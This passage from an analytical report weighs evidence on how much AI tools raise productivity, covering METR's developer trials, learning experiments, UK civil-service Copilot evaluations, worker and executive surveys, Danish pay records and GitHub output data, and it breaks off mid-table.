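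They then considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and old, and much of the knowledge needed was not written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The developers also overestimated the tools, which may be why they kept using them when they could have stopped.

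These explanations come from small subsets of the data, where a single correction can change the result. In the original analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that others would speed up with practice. After publication, a second developer reported a mistake and turned out to have had over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduces the speed-up for experienced users to about zero.

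The main limit of these trials is their setting. GitHub's trial of Copilot, which found a 56% time saving, had programmers write one small program from an empty file, while METR's participants were changing large programs they already knew. Both results can be right. Suppose, very crudely, that a programmer saves 56% of the time on small new programs and takes 19% longer on large familiar ones. If the two kinds of work would take equal time by hand, the programmer saves a little under a fifth overall. If new programs make up only a quarter of the work, the saving disappears. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), which reports a randomised trial with designers, makes the more general point that the setting, the tool and the design of the experiment all substantially affect the measured productivity gain.

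### The repeat, and the tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. In February 2026, it reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 developers came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
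| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Repeat, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Repeat, new recruits | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the new estimates rules out zero effect, but METR thinks developers were probably getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. It considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

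The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them than before declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. After the first trial, one participant had said they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason. Among those who joined the repeat, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

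An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten developers each have ten tasks that take 100 minutes apiece by hand. Two of the developers are enthusiasts who can do any task in 50 minutes with AI. For the other eight, AI cuts two of the tasks to 20 minutes and the rest only to 95.

| What gets into the trial | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every developer and every task | 10,000 | 7,400 | 26% |
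| The two enthusiasts refuse to join | 8,000 | 6,400 | 20% |
| The enthusiasts refuse, and four others each hold back their two best tasks for AI | 7,200 | 6,240 | 13% |

Even when nobody cheats and tasks are assigned fairly, a trial can measure half the true saving, because randomisation makes the two groups comparable only for the tasks that people submit.

The tasks developers held back in the repeat were probably ones where AI helped more than average. This inference relies on their judgement of which tasks AI is good at, and in the first trial they had been badly wrong about its overall effect. But their forecasts were still somewhat informative. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, and the slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew. METR can't work out from its data how much more AI helped on the tasks they held back.

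METR lists several smaller problems:

- **Pay.** METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working by hand.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If the hardest tasks are the ones people abandon, the tasks left in the no-AI group are too easy and AI looks worse than it is. The forecasts correct for some of this.
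- **Several agents at once.** A developer may set an agent to work on one task and do something else while waiting. If the developer reports the full hour the agent was running, the time with AI is too long. If the developer reports only the ten minutes spent giving instructions and checking, it may leave out the cost of switching back and forth.
- **Quality.** Some developers said the finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

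The last two could push the estimate in either direction, but METR considers them less serious than the refusals and the withheld tasks, so it treats the figures as probably a lower bound. The factor k, used earlier for how far studies overstate a benefit, is probably below 1 for the repeat, and a decision-maker who relied on the 4% would probably undercount the benefit. Independence from the developer does not protect a study from this and may make it worse, since a nonprofit has less to offer people for giving up their tools.

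METR is considering several new designs, but most would solve one problem and make another worse. If METR gave everyone the same fixed task, nobody could hold tasks back, but the trial would be more like the GitHub one and less like real work. Randomising developers instead of tasks, so that some used AI for everything and others for nothing, would also prevent this, but even more people would refuse to join and the comparison would be much less precise. Shorter and better-paid experiments look the most promising, though they would still provide little evidence about work that lasts for weeks.

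Anthropic's trial of Claude Code avoided the refusals by giving people a tool instead of taking one away, but this meant it could measure only the effect of offering the tool for free.

### Quality, and what people learn

METR could compare times fairly because its participants worked to strict project standards and reviewers checked the code. Most work gets less careful checking, and faster work can be worse. In a trial from July 2026, 128 knowledge workers were faster with AI throughout, but the quality of their work was lower when they were acquiring knowledge. A benefit estimate based only on hours saved would leave out that loss of quality.

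Other trials have found a similar gap between speed and quality. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI reliably makes people write faster, often by a lot, but that its effect on quality is mixed. In a well-known experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, most participants given ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. The review also covers a study in which skilled creative workers did worse when they used AI as a ghostwriter, because they stuck too closely to its draft. Using AI only for feedback did not hurt their performance, and it helped less skilled workers.

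People might also learn less when they let AI do the work, and a trial can detect this only if it tests them again afterwards without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did this with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Each time slot had two computer rooms, one of them randomly chosen to have access to AI. All the students then took a short test without AI, and came back about a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI.

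On the immediate test, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The test had five questions, so the gain is about a third of a question. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points over the others' average of 50.0%, and graders also rated the AI group's second essays somewhat higher. Only about 70% of the students with access to AI used it. If access made no difference to the rest, the immediate gain for those who used it was about ten points.

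The result depended on how students used the AI. Students who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, while students who had it write the essay got better marks that day but had lost the advantage in essay quality a week later. This is plausible and fits what other researchers have found, but the trial is weak evidence for it because students chose how to use the AI and only 9% of users mainly had it do the work. About 105 students were allowed AI and 70% of them used it, so that group was about seven people.

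Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite overall effect in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults used a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these, and the control group solved 74%.

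Most of that gap may come from a design mistake, which the team noticed and fixed. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, on the grounds that they couldn't do fractions, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying. The rule therefore removed about 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which kept its weakest members. In a larger second experiment, the team based exclusions on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to about a third of its former size, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, but it was still larger than chance would easily explain. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

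Participants in the two trials had very different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told their students that they would have to show what they had learned, and that their performance would affect their pay. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee for about 15 minutes of work and told participants there was no penalty for wrong answers, so it made sense to copy. A real workplace or school could resemble either trial.

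*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 Turkish high school pupils practised maths, some of them with GPT-4. The pupils with GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in the exam, where they had to work alone. A version of GPT-4 with built-in teaching support partly prevented this loss. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar loss in Anthropic's trial with programmers.

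Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem, with or without AI, and then did another exercise without it. People with less education gained the most from AI, which closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between them and the better educated on the first task. They kept part of that gain in the second exercise. Overall, the people who had used AI did no worse on the second exercise than those who hadn't.

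AI can leave people more or less able to work without it. The evidence fairly consistently suggests that the effect depends on whether they ask for explanations or answers, though most of this evidence comes from non-randomised comparisons. The same number of minutes saved can therefore come with a gain or a loss of skill, and a benefit estimate based only on time saved leaves out this difference. How much a loss of skill matters also depends on the person's role. It matters a great deal for students and for people whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

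### Who pays, and how quickly results go out of date

Middlebury College paid for the trial by Contractor and Reyes, who both work there, and METR paid for its own. Neither trial needed a company's permission, because both tested products that anyone could buy. This is the main advantage of trials over studies of usage logs. The method doesn't work for systems that aren't on sale, or for finding out what users in general do with a system.

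A research group without a commercial sponsor can still have an interest in the subject. METR told its recruits that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, since it sees that as a source of danger. This gives METR a reason to care about the answer, but no obvious reason to prefer a high or low figure.

Money also limits what independent researchers can find out. The 246 tasks in METR's first trial took about two hours each, so at $150 an hour the participants' time cost roughly $74,000. If the tasks in the repeat also averaged two hours, paying for 800 of them would have cost about $240,000 at the old rate, and cost about $80,000 at the new rate of $50 an hour. METR hasn't quantified how much the lower rate distorted the results. But a company that wanted a similar trial could easily have paid the higher rate, and would have had fewer refusals. The people most able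 to run a good trial often have a stake in how it comes out, and a funder without such a stake would learn a lot from spending a few hundred thousand dollars.

The other difficulty is that results go out of date. METR's participants did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and the paper came out in July. By August METR was starting a new trial because developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Taken at face value, the returning developers went from needing 19% more time with AI to needing 18% less in under a year. Anyone who cited the first trial in 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down was probably wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The Middlebury trial gave students GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the current version of the paper is dated October 2026.

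The time a tool saves depends on how good the tool is, so measurements of it soon go out of date. Results on learning depend more on whether people do the thinking themselves, and a better model may make it easier not to. I expect the finding about asking for answers to outlast any of the speed figures, although nobody has tested it on enough generations of models to be sure.

One response is to run smaller trials more often. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes quick, practitioner-led trials of an AI tutor called Medly for the science exams that pupils in England take at about 16. After adjustment, pupils who used the tutor scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a difference of 2.56 marks (interval 1.39 to 3.73). But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last, and the dropout rate was higher in the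 control group (33.2%) than in the tutored group (27.7%). The trial understates the tutor's effect if the pupils who left the control group were mostly the less motivated ones, and overstates it if they were mostly the more motivated ones. Quick trials are useful, but dropout on this scale creates much the same problem as in METR's repeat.

### What a timed task leaves out

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how long people take to do a list of tasks, and a job includes other work. METR's tasks did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing how to design a feature. Suppose a programmer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of task METR timed, and AI cuts that time by 18%. That saves a little over four hours, or about 11% of the week. Whether those hours are worth anything to the employer depends on what the programmer does with them.

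Some benefits don't show up as time saved. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although the tasks had taken longer with AI. Some said the work took less effort. That could be a benefit worth paying for, but it wouldn't be measured in a trial that only records time.

People also choose different tasks once they have AI. Some developers in the repeat said they now picked work that suited the tools, and METR warns that the difference in time may then not match the difference in value. Suppose a task takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand. If the developer would have done it anyway, AI saves 18 hours. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on it, the task was worth less than 20 hours of their time and presumably more than two, so the net benefit is between zero and 18 hours. A trial that times the task both ways will still measure a saving of 18 hours,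 because random assignment makes someone do by hand a job that nobody would otherwise have done that way.

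## Surveys and self-reported gains

METR knows of only one study in which researchers measured how much AI sped people up and also asked the same people how much they thought it had, and that is METR's own first trial. Before starting, the 16 programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, a gap of about 40 percentage points from what the programmers believed. Even at the low end of the trial's confidence interval, a 2% slowdown, the gap would be 22 points, which is more than the gain the programmers thought they had made.

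Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to see because nobody does the same job twice. A programmer who spends two hours and twenty minutes fixing a bug with AI can't know that it would have taken two hours by hand, and a twenty-minute difference is easy to miss when tasks range from a few minutes to several hours.

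Becker and colleagues offer some explanations. Over-optimism may have caused part of the slowdown as well as hiding it, by leading programmers to keep using AI. Some also found the work easier with AI. In the screen recordings, programmers who could use AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. Easier work may have seemed to take less time, though nobody tested this. Programmers who could use AI also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, which could have made them feel productive whether or not the extra code was useful.

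The programmers believed tasks took 20% less time, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast. Dividing every self-report by 1.5 to correct for this gap would apply a result from 16 people, working on code they knew very well with early-2025 tools, to everybody else. Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments, but some of the difference could be real progress, because most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later.

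### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, mostly academics, PhD students, software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable their work had become. For value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

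The median speed gain was 3x, and the median value gain ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on how the question was worded. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say they would have produced half as much without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR removed ten people whose answers were badly inconsistent, and only about a third of respondents had no warning signs in their answers.

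METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. This may be because they knew about the first trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, because they over-corrected, or because AI helps less with their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. In January 2026, a METR researcher used chat logs to estimate time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, and called these estimates a soft upper bound on the real gain. The tools seem to save METR's staff a lot of time on the tasks they hand over, which is compatible with a modest gain overall.

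Seven respondents claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two other claims because the work described did not match what METR thinks AI agents can do. Another respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR could check only two cases, and valuable work is often private, so these findings are a reason to doubt the largest claims but weak evidence about the typical answer.

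The respondents were also unlikely to be typical. METR found many of them through GitHub, X and its own staff's contacts, and half regularly used Claude Code. Looking back, they estimated their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. The programmers in METR's trial did most of their tasks in that month and one other, and they took longer with AI than without it. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the 1.3x as a measurement.

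### How a large speed gain can be a small value gain

Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't change the other 36 hours. If asked how long the week's work would have taken without AI, the academic would correctly answer 156 hours, a speed gain of 3.9x. METR uses almost the same example, with the same 3.9x, to explain why survey answers about speed can be so high.

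The academic had not built the website before because it was not worth 120 hours. If it is worth six hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 42 hours, and the value gain is 1.05x. The site could be worth more than six hours, but less than 120.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe how one of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps once it could produce a working one at the first attempt. Months of work had become minutes, which felt like an enormous increase in productivity. But he had built almost no personal software before, which suggests that he did not value it much. METR calls a job like this a "Cadillac task".

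METR (2026) puts the value gain between two measures of the speed gain, one based on the tasks people did before they had AI and the other on the tasks they do now. In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, at an hour each, and half writing pull requests (code changes submitted for review). A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while AI does not help with documents. With AI, the engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. METR assumes that the value of the day is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer needs both.

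| What is compared | Calculation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours by hand, 4.8 with AI | 67% |
| Value of the day | √(4 × 4) against √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| Time for the new day's work | 24 hours by hand, 8 with AI | 200% |

If AI only doubled the speed of pull requests, from an hour to half an hour, the three gains would be 33%, 41% and 50%. The differences between them grow as AI gets much better at some tasks than at others, as has been happening with coding agents. People asked about speed in a survey will usually think about the work they do now, so their answers will give the highest of the three figures.

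This ranking holds only if people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly. METR's first trial is evidence that they often don't. An engineer who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task may do more of that task and get less done overall. METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the ranking.

METR also applies the argument to the growth estimate that Anthropic based on a fivefold speed-up in its chat logs. Anthropic weighted its tasks by the work people did before AI, which should make the estimate too low. METR thinks it is probably too high anyway, because the task categories are broad. "Prepare reports and memos" covers both a memo that Claude can draft from notes in a minute and one that depends on three weeks of meetings. If people mostly bring Claude the first kind, and write more of them because they now take less time, the fivefold speed-up holds for those memos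 but not for the whole category.

Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. I find this persuasive, but Cadillac tasks cannot explain the result of METR's first trial, because the programmers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

### Microsoft Copilot in the British civil service

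In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The trial had no control group. Near the end, staff reported their daily saving by choosing a range, from under five minutes to over an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged them.

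Only 7,115 people answered, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average saving would fall to about 21 minutes. The Government Digital Service also could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

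Its report advises caution about the self-reported savings. In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025), the government described the methodology as "robust" and said AI tools were "liberating" civil servants. Microsoft did mention in its own account that the saving came from a "user perception study", and added that nine of the 12 organisations chose to keep their licences. Their decision to keep them is better evidence of value than a satisfaction score because the licences cost money, although the people deciding may have relied on the same survey.

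One of the 12 organisations ran a more careful evaluation of its own. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept diaries for one week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if staff reported that they had not used Copilot's output or would not have done the task without it. Of the department's 1,000 licence holders, 300 returned usable diaries.

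| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the department's averages by the number of times each kind of task appears in the diaries gives a rough daily total of nearly an hour per person before the adjustment and about 25 minutes after it. The adjusted figure is close to the 26 minutes from the wider trial, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the Government Digital Service did not ask anyone to subtract unused output or extra tasks.

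The adjustment tends to undervalue work that people would not have done without AI. Suppose someone uses AI to make an image in 20 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand, and would not otherwise have made it. The unadjusted method counts this as a saving of 100 minutes because it values the image at two hours' work, while the adjusted method counts it as a loss of 20 minutes because it gives the image no value. The real benefit is usually somewhere in between.

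The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. People with Copilot summarised reports more accurately, and in about 13 minutes instead of 42. They wrote emails at about the same speed. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. On data analysis in Excel, they were four and a half minutes slower and less accurate, although the people keeping diaries had reported saving two hours on each such task, one of the largest savings they reported. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, this was the only part of either evaluation in which someone timed the work and checked its quality.

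The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But it had collected little data on this because measuring productivity was not one of its key aims, so the lack of evidence does not prove that Copilot was useless.

A third study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and attitude to AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is an improvement on asking users alone, but the answers were still self-reports, the department had given licences to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, and nobody had surveyed either group before the trial.

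### Workers who see a gain and executives who don't

Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports on a Gallup poll in which 65% of US workers said AI had improved their own productivity over the past year, and 7% said AI had made it worse. Only 12% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation.

Executives report much smaller gains. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29%.

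These results can all be true. The same team surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. Suppose that in those 1.8 hours they do work that would otherwise take three. Each saves 1.2 hours, or 3% of a 40-hour week, and can truthfully tell a pollster that AI has helped. If half of the saved time goes into extra work, the firm gains 1.5%. If much of that extra work waits for somebody else's approval, the firm gains less. Some civil servants in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot said they had used the time for training or a lunchtime walk, which benefits them but will not appear in their employer's output. An executive looking at sales and headcount would struggle to notice a change of about 1% among everything else that affects a business over three years.

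The two surveys also asked different things. Gallup asked whether AI had helped, not by how much, so a worker who saves five minutes a week counts towards the 65% the same as one who saves a day. Some of the 65% may also be wrong, as the programmers in METR's first trial were when they said AI had helped them.

Mark Ma, a business researcher, offers another explanation in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), arguing that firms lose the gains by cutting jobs in the name of AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that firms whose staff felt better about AI were more productive. Frightened workers may use AI badly, but staff at successful firms may also feel better about most things, and the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

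Executives' answers are also self-reports, made on behalf of a whole firm, and few firms have a control group, so these answers shouldn't be treated as the measurement that corrects the workers' beliefs. Different surveys of executives also disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, and the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* gives their average reported gain as 1.8% for 2025 alone. That is about six times the 0.29% in the four-country survey. The samples, periods and questions differ, and I don't know how much of the gap each explains.

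In the four-country survey, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they had seen so far. American executives expected 2.3%, while American employees, though very positive about their own gains, expected only 0.9% at their firms.

### What people would give up to keep AI

Another way to value AI is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without it. Economists call this amount their willingness to accept. The method is useful for products that are free or cheap, because their price is a poor guide to what they are worth. It can also cover benefits other than saved time, such as making work less tiring.

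In August 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in the *Wall Street Journal* to estimate that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to Americans. Users wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month, which comes to roughly that total for 82 million users over 12 months. The $97 billion is consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Most of it does not appear in GDP, which counts what people spend.

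METR asked its technical workers a similar question about AI at work. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This fits the value answers surprisingly well. If pay exactly followed output, a worker whose output AI had raised by a factor of 1.4 would lose 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%, of their pay without it. At a factor of 2, they would lose half.

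But pay does not rise in step with output. If AI doubles what a programmer produces, most of the benefit goes to the employer at first, and the programmer might rationally give up very little pay to keep using AI. METR considers its evidence weak for this reason and others. It did not know people's salaries, so it had Claude guess them from employer and location. The answers also varied enormously, and some people offered to give up more than their entire estimated wage.

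Losing AI can also hurt mainly because others still have it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but on average would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A programmer whose colleagues all use coding agents might want a lot of money to stop using them, partly as compensation for falling behind. Adding up such sums across a workforce would overstate what AI is worth to the workforce as a whole. The method also leaves out any harm to people who were not asked.

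### What surveys are good for, and how to improve them

Surveys are cheap and quick, and can reach people whom no trial would cover. They can also pick up benefits that researchers did not think to measure. In the Department for Business and Trade's interviews, a member of staff with a hearing disability said that Copilot's meeting notes let them relax enough to take a sip of water without missing something. Colleagues who described themselves as neurodiverse were more satisfied with Copilot than others. The department ran dozens of statistical tests, so a few would have come out positive by chance, but the interviews support this result.

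Surveys are also easy to run inside AI companies, which use them partly to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research and so how risky it is becoming. METR notes that the surveys behind two of Anthropic's model releases had fewer than 20 respondents each. It mainly advises asking about value instead of speed and defining value carefully, since people tend to think in terms of speed unless told otherwise. It also suggests asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. They may have less of a stake in the answer than the person doing the work, though a manager who chose the tool has a stake too.

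To discourage wild answers about willingness to accept, METR would like to take away some people's AI tools for a month, so that anyone who named a price might be held to it. It would also ask employers what the tools are worth to them, and ask workers what they would give up to keep other tools, such as the internet or their calendar. If people would also give up a third of their salary for a calendar, the 29% would be much less impressive.

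METR has also considered combining surveys with time-use studies, in which people record how they spend their hours. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries are a simple version of this, and its two extra questions cut the reported saving by more than half at almost no cost. Any employer could copy them, and could also time a random sample of the tasks, with far more than 11 people, to find out how far off the remaining estimates are.

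Surveying the same people again would provide another check. METR's respondents predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. If METR asks them again in March 2027, it can compare their new answers with their forecasts. Both would still be beliefs, but people may forecast more carefully if they know someone will check.

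## Work records and national statistics

Employers, tax offices and software platforms keep records whether or not anyone is studying AI. A payroll system stores what each employee earned, a call centre stores how long each customer's problem took to solve, and GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code, stores every change they make. These records aren't kept to make AI look good, and they don't rely on anyone's guess about how long a task would have taken by hand. But pay and billing data may be a poor measure of benefit, and researchers still have to estimate what the records would have looked like without AI.

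### A call centre and a staggered rollout

The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, first circulated in 2023 but uses logs from before ChatGPT existed. It covers about 5,200 customer-support staff at a software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of them a tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, that suggested replies during customer chats. Staff with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced staff and close to zero for the best, whose work quality fell slightly.

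The researchers relied on a staggered rollout, in which staff get a tool at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Suppose teams A and B both resolve 2.0 problems an hour in October, and only A gets the tool in November. If A resolves 2.5 in December and B resolves 2.1, the tool has added 0.4 problems an hour.

This comparison can go wrong in two ways. Managers might give the tool first to teams that were already improving, so researchers check whether the teams were improving at the same rate beforehand. The comparison can also mislead once B gets the tool in January. Suppose the tool adds 0.4 for B, which reaches 2.5 by February, while A, still learning, gains 0.3 and reaches 2.8. An analyst who carelessly subtracted A's gain from B's would conclude that the tool adds only 0.1. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond checked their result with methods that leave out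 such comparisons.

The 15% figure is now out of date. It comes from one company using a model several generations old, and it measures how much AI helped people who typed replies to customers. Companies can now let an AI system answer customers directly.

### Danish pay records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys to the monthly pay records that the Danish tax authorities collect. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people to take part, from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered, and Statistics Denmark could match them to official records of their earnings, hours and occupation.

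In 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use them. The users had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and chatbots had not widened the gap, so comparing pay in 2024 alone would make the 9% look like an effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group's pay with the change in the other's. This design assumes that both groups' pay would have moved in parallel without chatbots, which they checked against records going back to 2021.

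*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Users as a whole reported saving a little under 3% of their working time (2.8% in the paper's 2025 version). Marketing professionals reported about 6%, and teachers less than 1%.

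The pay records can't show that the reported savings are imaginary. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, a saving of 3% would raise pay by at most 0.2%, which a study with a margin of 2% would not detect. The result is better evidence against large gains. If workers had become 15% more productive and a fifth of that gain had reached their pay, their pay would have risen by 3%, and the study would probably have detected it.

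Recorded hours are even less informative. A full-time employee who finishes a report early usually starts on something else, and 85% of users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks. Firms' output would be the obvious measure, but the Danish researchers had firms' financial accounts only up to 2022. Their study is therefore better evidence of who received the benefit than of how large it was. It found that workers had not received much of it, at least in pay.

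The records did show that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022, and that those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But that comparison group includes people who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change jobs because the new one pays more, so chatbot use may not explain the difference.

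The surveys also found that AI creates extra work for some people who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of them. A trial or survey of users would miss that work.

Payroll data can measure harms with the same method. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites a study of US payroll records in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6% in the jobs most exposed to AI between late 2022 and mid-2025. Denmark had a similar decline in several of the 11 occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment fell by 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that this encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points of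 the fall. Their method would not detect the effect of a firm that had not yet adopted AI but stopped hiring graduates because it expected AI to replace them.

### Much more code, a little more software

Programmers' output is easier to count than most people's. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. They measured six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions that people can use. The stages in between include commits, which are batches of changes a programmer saves, and pull requests.

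They looked separately at three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. A supervised agent edits files while the programmer watches. An autonomous agent works on a task alone and submits a pull request.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
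| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
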